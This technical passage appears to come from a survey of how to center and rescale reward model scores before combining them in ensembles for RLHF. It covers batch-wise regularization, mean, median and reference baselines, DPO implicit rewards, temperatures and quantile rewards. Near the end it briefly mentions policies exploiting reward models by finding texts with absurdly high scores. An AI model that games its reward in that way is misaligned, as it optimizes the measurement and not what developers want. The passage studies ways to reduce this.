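Such a small coefficient can be enough because shifting both scores in a pair equally doesn't change the likelihood. If the scores are 7 and 5, the likelihood term contributes 0.13 to the loss and the penalty contributes $0.01 \times 12^2 = 1.44$. Lowering both scores by 6 gives 1 and −1, which removes the penalty and leaves the likelihood term at 0.13. If each prompt has one pair and the network can shift each prompt's scores freely, every positive $\eta$ leads to the same final scores, and a larger one only speeds up convergence.

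A large coefficient does harm when a prompt has several pairs. If three responses score 2, 0 and −2 and raters compared all three pairs, the pair sums are 2, 0 and −2, and no common shift reduces the total penalty. Only moving the scores closer together reduces it, so the penalty compresses the model's scale. If raters instead compared two good answers with each other and two poor answers with each other, the penalty pulls the midpoint of each pair to zero, which would put the worse good answer below the better poor one. No comparison in the data contradicts this ordering, so only the network's tendency to score similar texts alike counteracts it.

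Other regularizers do not necessarily fix the offset. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) considers two regularizers for Bradley–Terry models of sports results. Adding fractional wins and losses to each matchup shrinks the gaps between competitors but leaves the overall level free, so the model still needs a centering constraint. Adding balanced results against a "phantom player" of fixed strength pulls every competitor towards that strength, which shrinks the gaps and fixes the level. With one pair per prompt, the pair-sum penalty fixes the level without shrinking the gaps.

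With this penalty, a score of zero corresponds to the midpoint of the training pair, which depends on which responses the developers collected. Suppose raters assign utilities of 0 and 2 to a weak language model's two answers, and 4 and 6 to a strong model's two answers to the same prompt. A reward model trained on the weak pair scores an answer of utility 1 as zero, and one trained on the strong pair scores an answer of utility 5 as zero. If both reward models are otherwise perfect, a new answer with utility 3 scores 2 under the first and −2 under the second. The penalty has therefore created an offset of 4 points between them, and the minimum of their scores is always the score from the model trained on the strong pair.

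This problem does not arise for Eisenstein and colleagues' preference-trained ensembles, since all members were trained on the same pairs. It would arise for an ensemble whose members were trained on different datasets, or for separate helpfulness and harmlessness models. Even with shared data, the penalty applies only to training prompts. On a new prompt, each network has to estimate where the midpoint would have been, and the members' estimates may differ.

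### Centering a whole batch

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a looser constraint, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR), which pushes the sum of all the scores in a training batch towards zero. Hong, Lee and colleagues designed BSR to reduce overfitting, not to make the reward models in an ensemble comparable. They trace overfitting to an excessive spread in the lengths of the hidden state vectors from which a reward model computes its scores. BSR limits this spread by penalizing extreme scores.

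The BSR paper ran controlled tests that used a separate reward model's scores as the true preferences. BSR was more accurate than the baseline methods in all four settings: familiar prompts answered by familiar language models, new prompts, answers from new language models, and both at once. On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, it improved accuracy on complex tasks by more than 5% over plain Bradley–Terry training. The paper also reports that using 8-billion-parameter BSR reward models to train a policy with the RLOO algorithm led to a 7% higher win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark and 40% shorter responses.

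BSR must have produced these gains by improving how the models rank or space responses to the same prompt, because removing offsets could not have produced any of them. The offset does not affect accuracy on pairs of answers to the same prompt. It also cancels in RLOO, which compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt.

BSR is a weak way to fix offsets. A model could add 5 to every score for a cooking question and subtract 5 from every score for a tax question, and the batch sum would still be zero. If the sum is positive, the penalty lowers every score in the batch, including those for prompts whose offset is already too low. With a squared penalty, reshuffling the batches many times would average out the influence of the other prompts, leaving a penalty on each prompt's own offset. But in a batch of 64 pairs with independent offsets of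 similar size, the other 63 prompts typically contribute about eight times as much to the sum as the prompt itself. A reward model makes only a few passes through its data, too few to average out most of that noise.

Hugging Face describes subtracting a model's average score over a whole dataset as a common way to center rewards. This also fails to remove offsets that vary by prompt, because it subtracts the same constant from all of a model's scores.

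### Subtracting the mean or median of sampled responses

Centering after training works on any finished reward model. The developer samples $n$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to the prompt, usually from the starting policy $\pi_0$, scores them with each reward model, and subtracts that model's own average:

$$b_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_i(x, y_j).$$

A score of zero now means that an answer is as good as an average answer from $\pi_0$, according to that reward model. The offset cancels exactly, even when $n$ is small or the prompt is unlike anything in the training data.

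Centering five reward models with 16 samples per prompt on 10,000 prompts requires generating 160,000 responses and computing 800,000 scores. If $\pi_0$ stays fixed, the developer does this once and stores the results. Best-of-$n$ and GRPO already sample a group of responses for each prompt, so centering on the group adds almost no computation. But in GRPO the group comes from the policy being trained, so the zero point moves as that policy changes.

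The sample mean also differs from the true mean by chance. If a model's scores for the prompt have standard deviation $s$, the standard error is $s/\sqrt n$, or 0.5 for $s = 2$ and $n = 16$. All responses to the prompt share this error, so it acts as a new, smaller offset. What matters for a minimum is how much the errors of two models differ, and that depends on whether they score the same samples. With equal spread and a correlation of $\rho$ between the two models' scores, the standard deviation of the difference is

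$$s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

if they share the samples. For $s=2$, $n=16$ and $\rho = 0.8$ this is 0.32. With separate samples for each model it would be 0.71. An unusually good batch of samples raises both averages, and sharing the batch lets most of that cancel.

The median is less precise than the mean when the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, with a standard error about 25% larger, but it is safer when a few samples are broken. If one of 16 responses is gibberish and one model scores it at −30 while another scores it at −3, the difference moves the two means apart by 1.7 points and barely changes the medians. The median also has an advantage when models space the responses differently. If two models rank an odd number of samples identically, they have the same median response, so subtracting the median leaves the same responses above zero for both models. Subtracting the mean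 can leave different responses above zero, because the two means can fall at different places in the ranking. A developer can also subtract a higher quantile than the median, as Wang and colleagues do before their log-sigmoid transformation.

Centering discards whatever the sampled responses have in common, whichever of these methods is used. If $\pi_0$ answers a question badly every time, its average bad answer scores 0, the same as its average good answer to an easier question. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, an October 2026 paper on training software-engineering agents, handles this by using centered scores only as an auxiliary reward. Its method groups the agent's attempts at a task by outcome, fits a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons within each group, and standardizes the scores within the group because they have no common scale across tasks. It then shrinks scores that are near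 zero, so which differences count as negligible depends on the group mean. An attempt that is alone in its group gets no auxiliary reward because there is nothing to compare it with.

### Subtracting the score of one fixed response

The reference value that takes the least computation is the score of a single stored response $y_0$ to the same prompt, such as a human-written answer, because each model scores only one extra text per prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i(x,y_0)\big)$ is the predicted probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y_0$. This probability is one half when the centered score is zero and higher when the score is positive.

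However, this correction depends on how well each model scores a single text. Suppose model 2 scores $y_0$ 3 points too low because the text's style is unusual. All of model 2's centered scores for that prompt then rise by 3, so the minimum across models will rarely be model 2's score. Using the average score of many samples as the baseline would dilute such an error. The risk is larger when $y_0$ differs from the texts in the training data, as a human-written answer might if the models learned from comparisons between machine-written ones.

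Using the same reference text for every prompt also makes centered scores hard to compare across prompts. A polite refusal, for example, is a good answer to a request for help with a crime but a poor answer to a request for a soup recipe. With a refusal as the reference, soup recipes get higher centered scores than equally good answers to the criminal request, so a developer who pools the scores would favour the recipes. The minimum across models is still meaningful for comparing answers to one prompt, because every model's scores are centered on the same response.

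Rafailov and colleagues describe the human-written baseline in earlier reinforcement learning work as essentially a one-sample estimate of the normalizing term $\gamma \log Z(x)$. This estimate is crude. Even if $y_0$ came from $\pi_0$, its expected score would be the average score, which is lower than $\gamma \log Z(x)$ unless all responses score the same.

### The zero of an implicit reward

A policy $\pi$ trained by Direct Preference Optimization defines a reward implicitly:

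$$\hat r(x,y) = \gamma \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

This reward has no free offset, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one:

$$\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\gamma} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 1.$$

Adding $C(x)$ to $\hat r$ would multiply the left-hand side by $e^{C(x)/\gamma}$, so only $C(x) = 0$ satisfies the equation. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, subtracting the offset $\gamma \log Z(x)$ from any reward $r$ puts it in this form. Each class of rewards that differ only by an offset therefore contains exactly one implicit reward. Computing it requires the response's probability under $\pi$ and $\pi_0$, but no further sampling.

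It would be wrong to conclude that implicit rewards from different policies are ready for a minimum. The average response from $\pi_0$ does not score 0. Taking the expectation of $\hat r$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\,\hat r(x,y) = -\gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

which is negative whenever training has changed the policy, and more so the further it has moved. If the rewards are roughly Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, the average is $-s^2/(2\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 1$, a policy with $s = 1$ puts the average response at −0.5, and a policy with the same ranking but $s = 2$ puts it at −2. The difference in scale has turned into a difference in offset, so a minimum would lean towards the second policy's scores. This is why Barla and colleagues, who take a minimum over log-ratios, still subtract each policy's average first.

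The comparisons don't control the offset on the responses people care about, either. The training loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios in a pair, so both can fall together. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, recount an earlier observation that Direct Preference Optimization can make even the preferred answers less likely. Both answers in a pair can then have strongly negative implicit rewards, while the lost probability goes to texts outside the dataset. Two policies can fit every comparison equally well but shift different amounts of probability to those texts. Their implicit rewards then differ by an offset on the few responses being compared, even though both satisfy the sum-to-one condition over all possible texts.

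### Why worst-case training needs a reference

Taking the minimum over an ensemble resembles pessimism, a method theorists have studied that chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across all reward functions that fit the comparisons reasonably well. Trusting the single best fit can fail badly. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) construct a problem with four possible responses in which the policy based on the best-fitting reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons it learns from. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ comparisons.

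A naive worst case over all reward functions that fit the comparisons is minus infinity for every policy, because if $r$ fits them, so does $r$ minus any constant, however large. Limiting rewards to a fixed range makes the worst case finite, but the zero point then depends on the limits of that range.

Zhu and colleagues show the problem with one prompt and two responses. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum $\theta_1\phi_1 + \theta_2\phi_2$ of two known features, and that the responses have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Comparing the responses reveals only $\theta_2$, because the first feature is the same in both, so $\theta_1$ is an offset that cancels. The uncertainty about the first response's reward therefore grows without limit as the regularization of $\theta$ goes to zero. Subtracting the second response's features from the first's leaves $(0,1)$, and the uncertainty stays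 bounded. As a rule of thumb, they suggest subtracting the most common feature vector in the data.

Their remark that subtracting a constant vector does not change the resulting policy is true for any single reward, but not for the worst case over several. Suppose the data put $\theta_2$ between −0.3 and 0.7. If rewards are measured relative to the second response, the first is worth −0.3 in the worst case and the second is worth 0, so the second wins. If they are measured relative to the first response, the second is worth −0.7 in the worst case and the first is worth 0, so the first wins.

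A more general method, from Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, works with arbitrary reward functions, including neural networks. It finds the reward with the highest likelihood and keeps the set $\mathcal{R}$ of all rewards whose log-likelihood lies within a chosen margin of it. For a single prompt, it then solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\, r(x,y) \Big),$$

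where $\mu$ is a reference policy. Any offset appears in both expectations and cancels. Zhan and colleagues explain that the reference is necessary because the comparisons limit the uncertainty about differences between two rewards, but not about the reward of one response alone. A later paper, *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), calls the reference essential for the same reason.

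If $\pi$ equals the reference $\mu$, the expression in brackets in the formula is 0 for every reward in the set. The best policy therefore has a worst case of at least 0, so it is at least as good as $\mu$ if the true reward is in the set. Zhan and colleagues recommend setting $\mu$ to a policy that produced the training responses, because the learned policy is then, with high probability, at least as good as that one. Replacing the expectation under $\mu$ with a sample average adds a term to their error bound that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons.

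An ensemble's minimum behaves similarly when the reference is a single response. The table takes the unshifted scores of a, b and c from the earlier example and centers both models on different references. Bold marks the response with the highest minimum.

| Reference | Model 1's scores (a, b, c) | Model 2's scores (a, b, c) | Minimum (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| response a | 0, −0.5, −2.5 | 0, 2, 2.5 | **0**, −0.5, −2.5 |
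| response b | 0.5, 0, −2 | −2, 0, 0.5 | −2, **0**, −2 |
| response c | 2.5, 2, 0 | −2.5, −0.5, 0 | −2.5, −0.5, **0** |
| mean of a, b and c | 1, 0.5, −1.5 | −1.5, 0.5, 1 | −1.5, **0.5**, −1.5 |

Each response wins when it is the reference, because another response can beat it only if every model scores that response higher, and the models in this example disagree about every pair. All four rows remove the arbitrary offsets correctly but produce three different winners. Choosing a reference therefore means choosing which response to keep when the models disagree. A developer who centers on a human-written answer will keep it unless every model scores another response higher, while one who centers on the average sample favours responses that every model rates well above average.

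Zhan and colleagues' theory takes the worst case once, after averaging over the policy's responses, while the usual ensemble method takes a separate minimum for each response, which is stricter. If one model scores two responses at 1 and −1 and another scores them at −1 and 1, the minimum for each response is −1, but a policy that picks each response half the time averages 0 under both models. So when the reference is a mean, taking the minimum for each response doesn't guarantee a result at least as good as the reference policy.

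Cen and colleagues turn the worst case into a simple training loss, and their derivation shows how the reference affects the policy. Let $J^\star(r)$ be the highest value that KL-regularized training can reach under reward $r$. To be pessimistic, they fit the comparisons while penalizing rewards with a high $J^\star(r)$. Adding an offset $c(x)$ to the reward changes $J^\star$ by the average of $c(x)$ over prompts, so a model could lower the penalty without limit by subtracting ever larger constants. They therefore require the average reward to be zero under a fixed "calibration policy" $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$.

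For the optimal policy $\pi_r$, the quantity $r(x,y) - \gamma \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$ is the same for every response. Its average under $\pi_r$ is $J^\star(r)$, so its average under $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$ is $J^\star(r)$ too. The reward part of that second average is zero by assumption, which leaves

$$J^\star(r) = -\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

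Penalizing a high $J^\star$ is thus the same as rewarding the policy for giving high probability to responses from $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$. The method becomes Direct Preference Optimization with this extra term. If $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$ is the starting policy, the term keeps the trained policy close to it. If $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$ is the distribution of preferred answers in the dataset, the term keeps those answers likely, which counters the falling probabilities described above. When new comparisons arrive during training, Cen and colleagues reverse the term's sign so that it pushes the policy away from $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$ and encourages exploration. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) derives a related objective by subtracting the reward of a baseline policy's response, and Cen and colleagues interpret it as another choice of $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$.

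Their zero condition averages over all prompts, which is enough for their purpose because $J^\star$ depends only on the average offset. The condition is too weak for a minimum across an ensemble, since offsets of 5 on one prompt and −5 on another satisfy it but still distort the choice on both prompts.

### Scores trained on absolute labels

Reward models trained on ratings of single responses need no offset correction, because their regression loss already ties the scores to the labels. If two models are trained to predict grades from 0 to 4, both estimate the expected grade, so the minimum of their scores is the lower of two estimates of the same number. Eisenstein and colleagues rely on this in one of their three tasks, where the reward models were trained on labelled examples to judge whether a summary follows from its source document.

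The labels must share a scale. If one group of raters uses 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4, or is stricter, the scores of the models trained on those labels will differ too. Classifiers that output log-odds also depend on how common each label is in their training data. If two classifiers are trained on the same kinds of safe and unsafe answers, but safe answers make up half of one dataset and a tenth of the other, their log-odds for the same answer will differ by about $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. This shift is the same for every prompt, so one constant per model corrects it.

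Per-prompt centering would do damage here by hiding cases where every answer is unsafe. If three answers to a dangerous request have predicted safety grades of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 out of 4, subtracting their mean gives −0.1, 0 and 0.1, which makes the best of them look above average.

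## Ways to put scores on a common scale

Centering does not change the gaps between a reward model's scores, so a model with wider gaps still has more influence on the mean of the centered scores. Dividing a model's scores by a constant can correct a difference in scale that stretches all of its gaps by the same factor, but some causes distort large gaps more than small ones, and no single constant can undo that.

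### Why reward models differ in scale

A Bradley–Terry model fits the gap between two responses' scores to the log-odds that raters prefer one over the other, so the gap depends on how consistently the raters chose. If they prefer one response 90% of the time, the best-fitting gap is $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$. If hurried raters judge the same pair and prefer that response only 70% of the time, the gap is 0.85. A model trained on the hurried raters' labels can rank every response in the same order as one trained on the first raters' labels, but with gaps less than half as wide.

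Random annotator mistakes shrink large score gaps proportionally more than small ones. Suppose annotators click the wrong button in 10% of comparisons. A true preference of 70% then appears in the data as 66%, and the score gap falls from 0.85 to 0.66. A true preference of 99% appears as 89.2%, and the gap falls from 4.60 to 2.11. At this error rate, no gap can exceed 2.20, however obvious the better answer is.

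Cleaning the labels widens the gaps again. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked three to five annotators to compare each pair, averaged the three most similar judgements, and dropped pairs where these differed widely or averaged out to no preference. Agreement between raters, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect), rose from 0.489 to 0.878. This improves the training labels but makes the raters look more certain than they were. Majority voting, a simpler form of cleaning, has the same effect. If each of three raters prefers a response with probability 70%, the majority prefers it with probability 78.4%, which widens the gap from 0.85 to 1.29.

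Training length matters too, because the gaps keep widening once a network orders all its training pairs correctly. For one pair with gap $\Delta$, the loss $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ is 0.0067 at $\Delta = 5$ and 0.000045 at $\Delta = 10$. If gradient descent could act on the gap directly, the gap would grow at the rate

$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta + e^{\Delta} = t + \text{constant}.$$

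For large $t$ the gap is close to $\log t$. It grows without limit, but slowly: doubling the training time adds about 0.69.

The loss function itself can change the scale. The annotators of HelpSteer2-Preference also recorded a strength $m$, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tried two losses that use it:

$$\text{margin: } -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \text{scaled: } -m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

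If 90% of raters agree on a pair and all report the same strength, minimizing the expected margin loss gives a gap of 3.10 for $m=1$ and 5.08 for $m=3$, compared with 2.20 for the ordinary loss. The scaled loss also gives 2.20, because $m$ multiplies the loss for both outcomes and cancels. It widens the gap only when the majority feels more strongly than the minority. If 70% call a response much better and 30% call it slightly worse, their total weights are 2.1 and 0.3, and the gap is $\log 7 = 1.95$, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary loss.

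Benchmark accuracy shows little of the difference between these losses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch with each one. The models trained with the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5 on RewardBench, and the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7.

### The scores of released models

*RewardBench* (2024), the paper behind the benchmark, recorded the scores that each model gave to the test responses. Models trained with Direct Preference Optimization produced large negative numbers, because their scores add up log-probabilities over a whole response. Reward models with a single score output should ideally have produced something close to a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which suits reinforcement learning, but they normally did not. The best model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* ranged from −33.50 to 2.65 on RewardBench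 responses. A regression model trained on ratings from 0 to 4 typically stays within that interval. (A range over many prompts mixes offset and scale, so −33.50 might reflect a low offset on one prompt rather than an enormous gap.)

Scores converted to the same nominal range can still have different distributions. *RewardVerse* (2026) maps the outputs of six video reward models onto a range from 1 to 5 to compare their distributions. Two place most videos near the bottom, two place many near the top, and one clusters its scores at a few values. The sixth uses the range broadly, but its distribution still differs from that of the human ratings. If a developer averaged the six mapped scores, the models that use more of the range would have more influence.

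*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) warns against comparing models by the average gap between their scores for preferred and rejected responses. A larger gap may come from the training objective and doesn't necessarily mean the model is more certain.

One can still compare score gaps within a single model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes questions with several correct answers and tests whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Multiplying all the scores by 10 would increase the gap and the spread by the same factor, so the test can detect poor spacing but not a difference in scale.

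### Dividing by one standard deviation

The simplest correction uses one number per model. Score the same validation responses with every model, center the scores within each prompt, and pool what remains. With $P$ prompts and $n$ responses to each, model $i$'s standard deviation is

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{P(n-1)}\sum_{x}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(r_i(x,y_j) - \bar r_i(x)\big)^2},$$

where $\bar r_i(x)$ is the model's average score for the prompt. Then divide all of its centered scores by $s_i$.

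If scores are not centered within each prompt before their standard deviation is computed, differences between prompts inflate it. In the six models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured, 34% to 64% of the variance lay between prompts. The standard deviation of such a model's raw scores is 1.23 to 1.67 times its standard deviation within prompts. Dividing by the raw standard deviation could therefore give two models with identical score gaps within prompts gaps that differ by 35%.

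With 500 prompts and eight responses to each, the sampling error in $s_i$ is only about 1.2% if the scores are Gaussian. The choice of validation prompts matters more. If a model's scores vary widely among answers to a programming prompt but little among answers to a chat prompt, $s_i$ depends on the share of programming prompts in the set.

A larger problem, at least for ensembles, is that a model's errors add to the standard deviation of its scores. Suppose the true quality of responses has a standard deviation of 1, and model 1's score equals the true quality. Model 2's score is half the true quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.87. Both models' scores have a standard deviation of 1, so dividing by it changes nothing. But a response that is one unit better scores 1 point higher with model 1 and only half a point higher, on average, with model 2.

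### Fitting a temperature

The raters' choices can supply a unit that doesn't have this defect. Take comparisons that the model did not train on, and choose the number $T$ that minimizes

$$-\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i(x,y^+) - r_i(x,y^-)}{T}\right).$$

Dividing the scores by this *temperature* $T$ makes the gaps fit the observed log-odds as well as a single factor allows. If training went on too long and doubled every gap, $T$ is near 2. Offsets cancel in the formula, so the scores can be centered before or after the division.

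Suppose two models separate every held-out pair by 2 points. Model 1 agrees with the raters 88% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1.99 and a temperature of about 1. Model 2 agrees only 60% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.41 and a temperature of 4.9. Their standard deviations may well be equal, but dividing by temperature cuts model 2's gaps to about a fifth. That seems right for an ensemble, because a model that is often wrong provides weaker evidence. A model that does no better than chance gets an infinite temperature and drops out of the mean.

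The fit needs a reasonable number of comparisons. The HelpSteer2-Preference validation set has 352 pairs, which give $1/T$ a standard error of about 12% if the typical gap is 1 unit of log-odds.

A single temperature can't correct a nonlinear distortion of the scale. With the margin loss and $m=1$, pairs with 90% and 70% agreement end up with gaps of 3.10 and 1.43. Restoring the correct log-odds of 2.20 and 0.85 would take temperatures of 1.41 and 1.69, so no single temperature corrects both. One could instead fit a curve that converts each gap into the right log-odds. But with three responses, the converted gap from the first to the third would differ from the sum of the converted gaps from the first to the second and from the second to the third, so no set of scores, one per response, could produce all three gaps.

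The fitted unit is the log-odds of the held-out labels, so it also depends on annotators' misclicks and on whether the labels are majority votes. This hardly matters for an ensemble if all members are fitted on the same comparisons. Even after fitting, a unit of helpfulness score may not deserve the same weight as a unit of harmlessness score.

### Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation

Neither correction helps if a model's scale varies from prompt to prompt. The developer can then standardize the scores for each prompt, dividing the centered scores by the standard deviation $s_i(x)$ of that model's scores for that prompt. GRPO does this with a single reward, and per-reward normalization does it with each reward when there are several.

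The drawback is that all prompts end up with the same spread of scores. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest score after each correction, for a model that scores three responses to one prompt at 2, 0 and −2, and three responses to another at 0.03, 0 and −0.03. The single standard deviation is computed over both prompts together, and the temperature is assumed to be 2.

| Correction | Gap on the first prompt | Gap on the second prompt |
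|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 0.06 |
| one standard deviation (1.41) | 2.83 | 0.04 |
| temperature of 2 | 2 | 0.03 |
| each prompt's standard deviation | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| each prompt's standard deviation plus 1 | 1.52 | 0.06 |

Before standardization, the model predicted that raters would prefer the best response over the worst 98% of the time on the first prompt, but only 51% of the time on the second. Standardizing the scores removes this difference.

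Per-prompt standardizing does more damage when the developer adds up several models' scores. If model 1 scores three responses to one prompt at 2, 0 and −2, and model 2 scores them at −0.03, 0 and 0.03, the raw scores sum to 1.97, 0 and −1.97. After per-prompt standardizing, all three sums are 0, because a difference of 0.06 in model 2 cancels a difference of 4 in model 1.

Tiny differences between scores are often just error. Suppose a model's scores consist of true quality plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.3. On a prompt where the true quality of the responses has a standard deviation of 1.5, error makes up 4% of the variance in scores. On a prompt where that standard deviation is only 0.1, error makes up 90%. Standardizing the scores within each prompt gives both sets the same spread, which mostly amplifies error in the second set.

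The standard deviation is itself uncertain when it comes from a few samples. For Gaussian scores its relative standard error is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(n-1)}},$$

which is 27% for eight responses and 9% for 64. With eight responses, the estimate falls between 0.49 and 1.51 times the true value 95% of the time, so the same true gap can come out three times as wide in one group as in another. Scoring the same eight responses with both models helps less than it does for the mean. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the ratio of their two standard deviations still has an error of about 23%.

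Rescaling scores to the same spread on every prompt discards any information the spread carries about how much the responses differ in quality. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much information is lost, and human labels suggest that the spread does carry some. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of annotators' preferences and the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings. Of the strong preferences, 93% were between responses whose ratings differed by 3 or 4 points on the five-point scale.

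A Bradley–Terry gap measures how much raters agree, not how much is at stake. If 98% of raters prefer the version of a poem without a typo, the gap is 3.89. The gap is only 0.41 if they split 60 to 40 over two answers to a medical question, even if the worse answer would injure someone. Keeping the spread of a model's scores therefore preserves the model's confidence, but it preserves differences in stakes only to the extent that people agree more when more is at stake.

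A developer can also partly equalize the spread of scores across prompts by adding a constant to the denominator, as in the last row of the table. Prompts with wide spreads then end up with more similar spreads, while nearly tied responses stay nearly tied. The constant has to suit every model's units, so the developer should first divide each model's scores by that model's single standard deviation or its temperature.

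### Ranks and quantiles

One can also discard the gaps entirely and keep the order. The usual way is to replace a score by its quantile among responses from the starting policy $\pi_0$ to the same prompt:

$$q_i(x,y) = \Pr_{y' \sim \pi_0}\big(r_i(x,y') < r_i(x,y)\big) + \tfrac12 \Pr_{y' \sim \pi_0}\big(r_i(x,y') = r_i(x,y)\big).$$

A quantile of 0.8 means that the reward model scores the response above 80% of the starting policy's responses. Any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the quantile the same, so using it removes the offset and scale, as well as nonlinear distortions that a temperature can't fix.

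In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) call this a calibrated reward. When applied to temperatures, "calibrated" instead means that a model predicts the right share of raters. They estimate the quantile by sampling 100 responses per prompt in advance. Their error bound guarantees, with 95% probability, that every estimate for a given prompt is within about 0.14 of the true quantile.

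To show that the correction is needed, they scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a helpfulness model and plotted the scores against their ranks. For most prompts, the plot deviated from a straight line, by an amount that varied between prompts. This shows that the shape of the score distribution varies, but not that the model is wrong. Scores from a reward model that predicted every rater's choice probability perfectly would also deviate from the line unless the quality of the responses were uniformly distributed.

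Training on the quantile gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than training on the raw score or on several competing objectives, in separate tests with a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model. On summarization, it matched the best of these alternatives. The judge was a larger reward model that agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the same quantile for a different reason. Sampling normally gives a poor estimate of the normalizing factor $Z(x)$ in KL-regularized training, because rare responses with very high rewards dominate it. They calculate that, for Gaussian rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and $\gamma = 0.1$, estimating $Z(x)$ by sampling would take about $10^{40}$ responses. Quantiles of the starting policy's own responses follow a uniform distribution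 between 0 and 1, provided ties are rare, so the factor has an exact value:

$$Z(x) = \int_0^1 e^{u/\gamma}\,du = \gamma\big(e^{1/\gamma} - 1\big).$$

It is the same for every prompt and every reward model. The method can then fit the policy to one scored response at a time instead of a pair. On LeetCode programming problems, with the share of passed tests as the reward, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average pass rate from 20.9% to 32.7%. Direct Preference Optimization reached 30.2%. Performance improved when Matrenok and colleagues sampled more responses to estimate the quantiles.

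Quantile scores have the same uniform distribution on every prompt, so they discard how much the responses differ in quality. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the optimal policy's responses beat 90% of the starting policy's responses on average, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is 1.30, on every prompt. Balashankar and colleagues prove a general version of this result and treat it as an advantage, because one can choose settings without knowing the reward model. It also means that training moves the policy as far on a prompt where all the answers are equally good as on one where half of them are dangerous.

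Quantiles also compress the extremes. For Gaussian scores, moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation and raises the quantile by 0.1. Moving from the 99th to the 99.9th takes three times as large an improvement and raises it by 0.009. With 100 samples, any response that beats them all gets exactly 1, so a policy that has moved far beyond the starting policy receives no further signal. Similarly, a response slightly worse than the worst sample gets 0, the same as a catastrophic one. One benefit of the compression is that a policy gains little from finding a text to which the reward model gives an absurdly high score. Balashankar and colleagues report less exploitation of this kind with quantiles.

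Both groups can restore some of the shape by transforming the quantile. When they plan to use best-of-4 afterwards, Balashankar and colleagues train on $e^{10q}$, which emphasizes the top of the range. This raised the best-of-4 win rate over the strongest competing method by up to 3 percentage points on helpfulness and 8 on summarization. But the transformation is the same for all prompts, so it cannot restore differences between prompts.

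Neither paper's experiments combine rewards, but the three responses from the earlier examples show what would happen if they did. Model 1 scores a, b and c at 1, 0.5 and −1.5, and model 2 scores them at −1.5, 0.5 and 1. If these three are the only samples, their quantiles are 0.83, 0.5 and 0.17 under model 1 and the reverse under model 2. The mean quantile is 0.5 for all three, whereas the mean raw score is highest for b because both models score it close to their top response. The minimum quantile is also highest for b. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right, since its purpose is to find good responses. That is correct for best-of-$n$ with one model, but a compromise between two models depends on how far apart each model scores the responses.

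### Fixed ratings

A developer who can collect more labels may avoid the problem by training the model on a scale whose values have a meaning. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of ratings instead of one unbounded score. The predicted probability that a rater prefers one response to another is the probability that a rating drawn from the first response's distribution is higher than one drawn from the second's.

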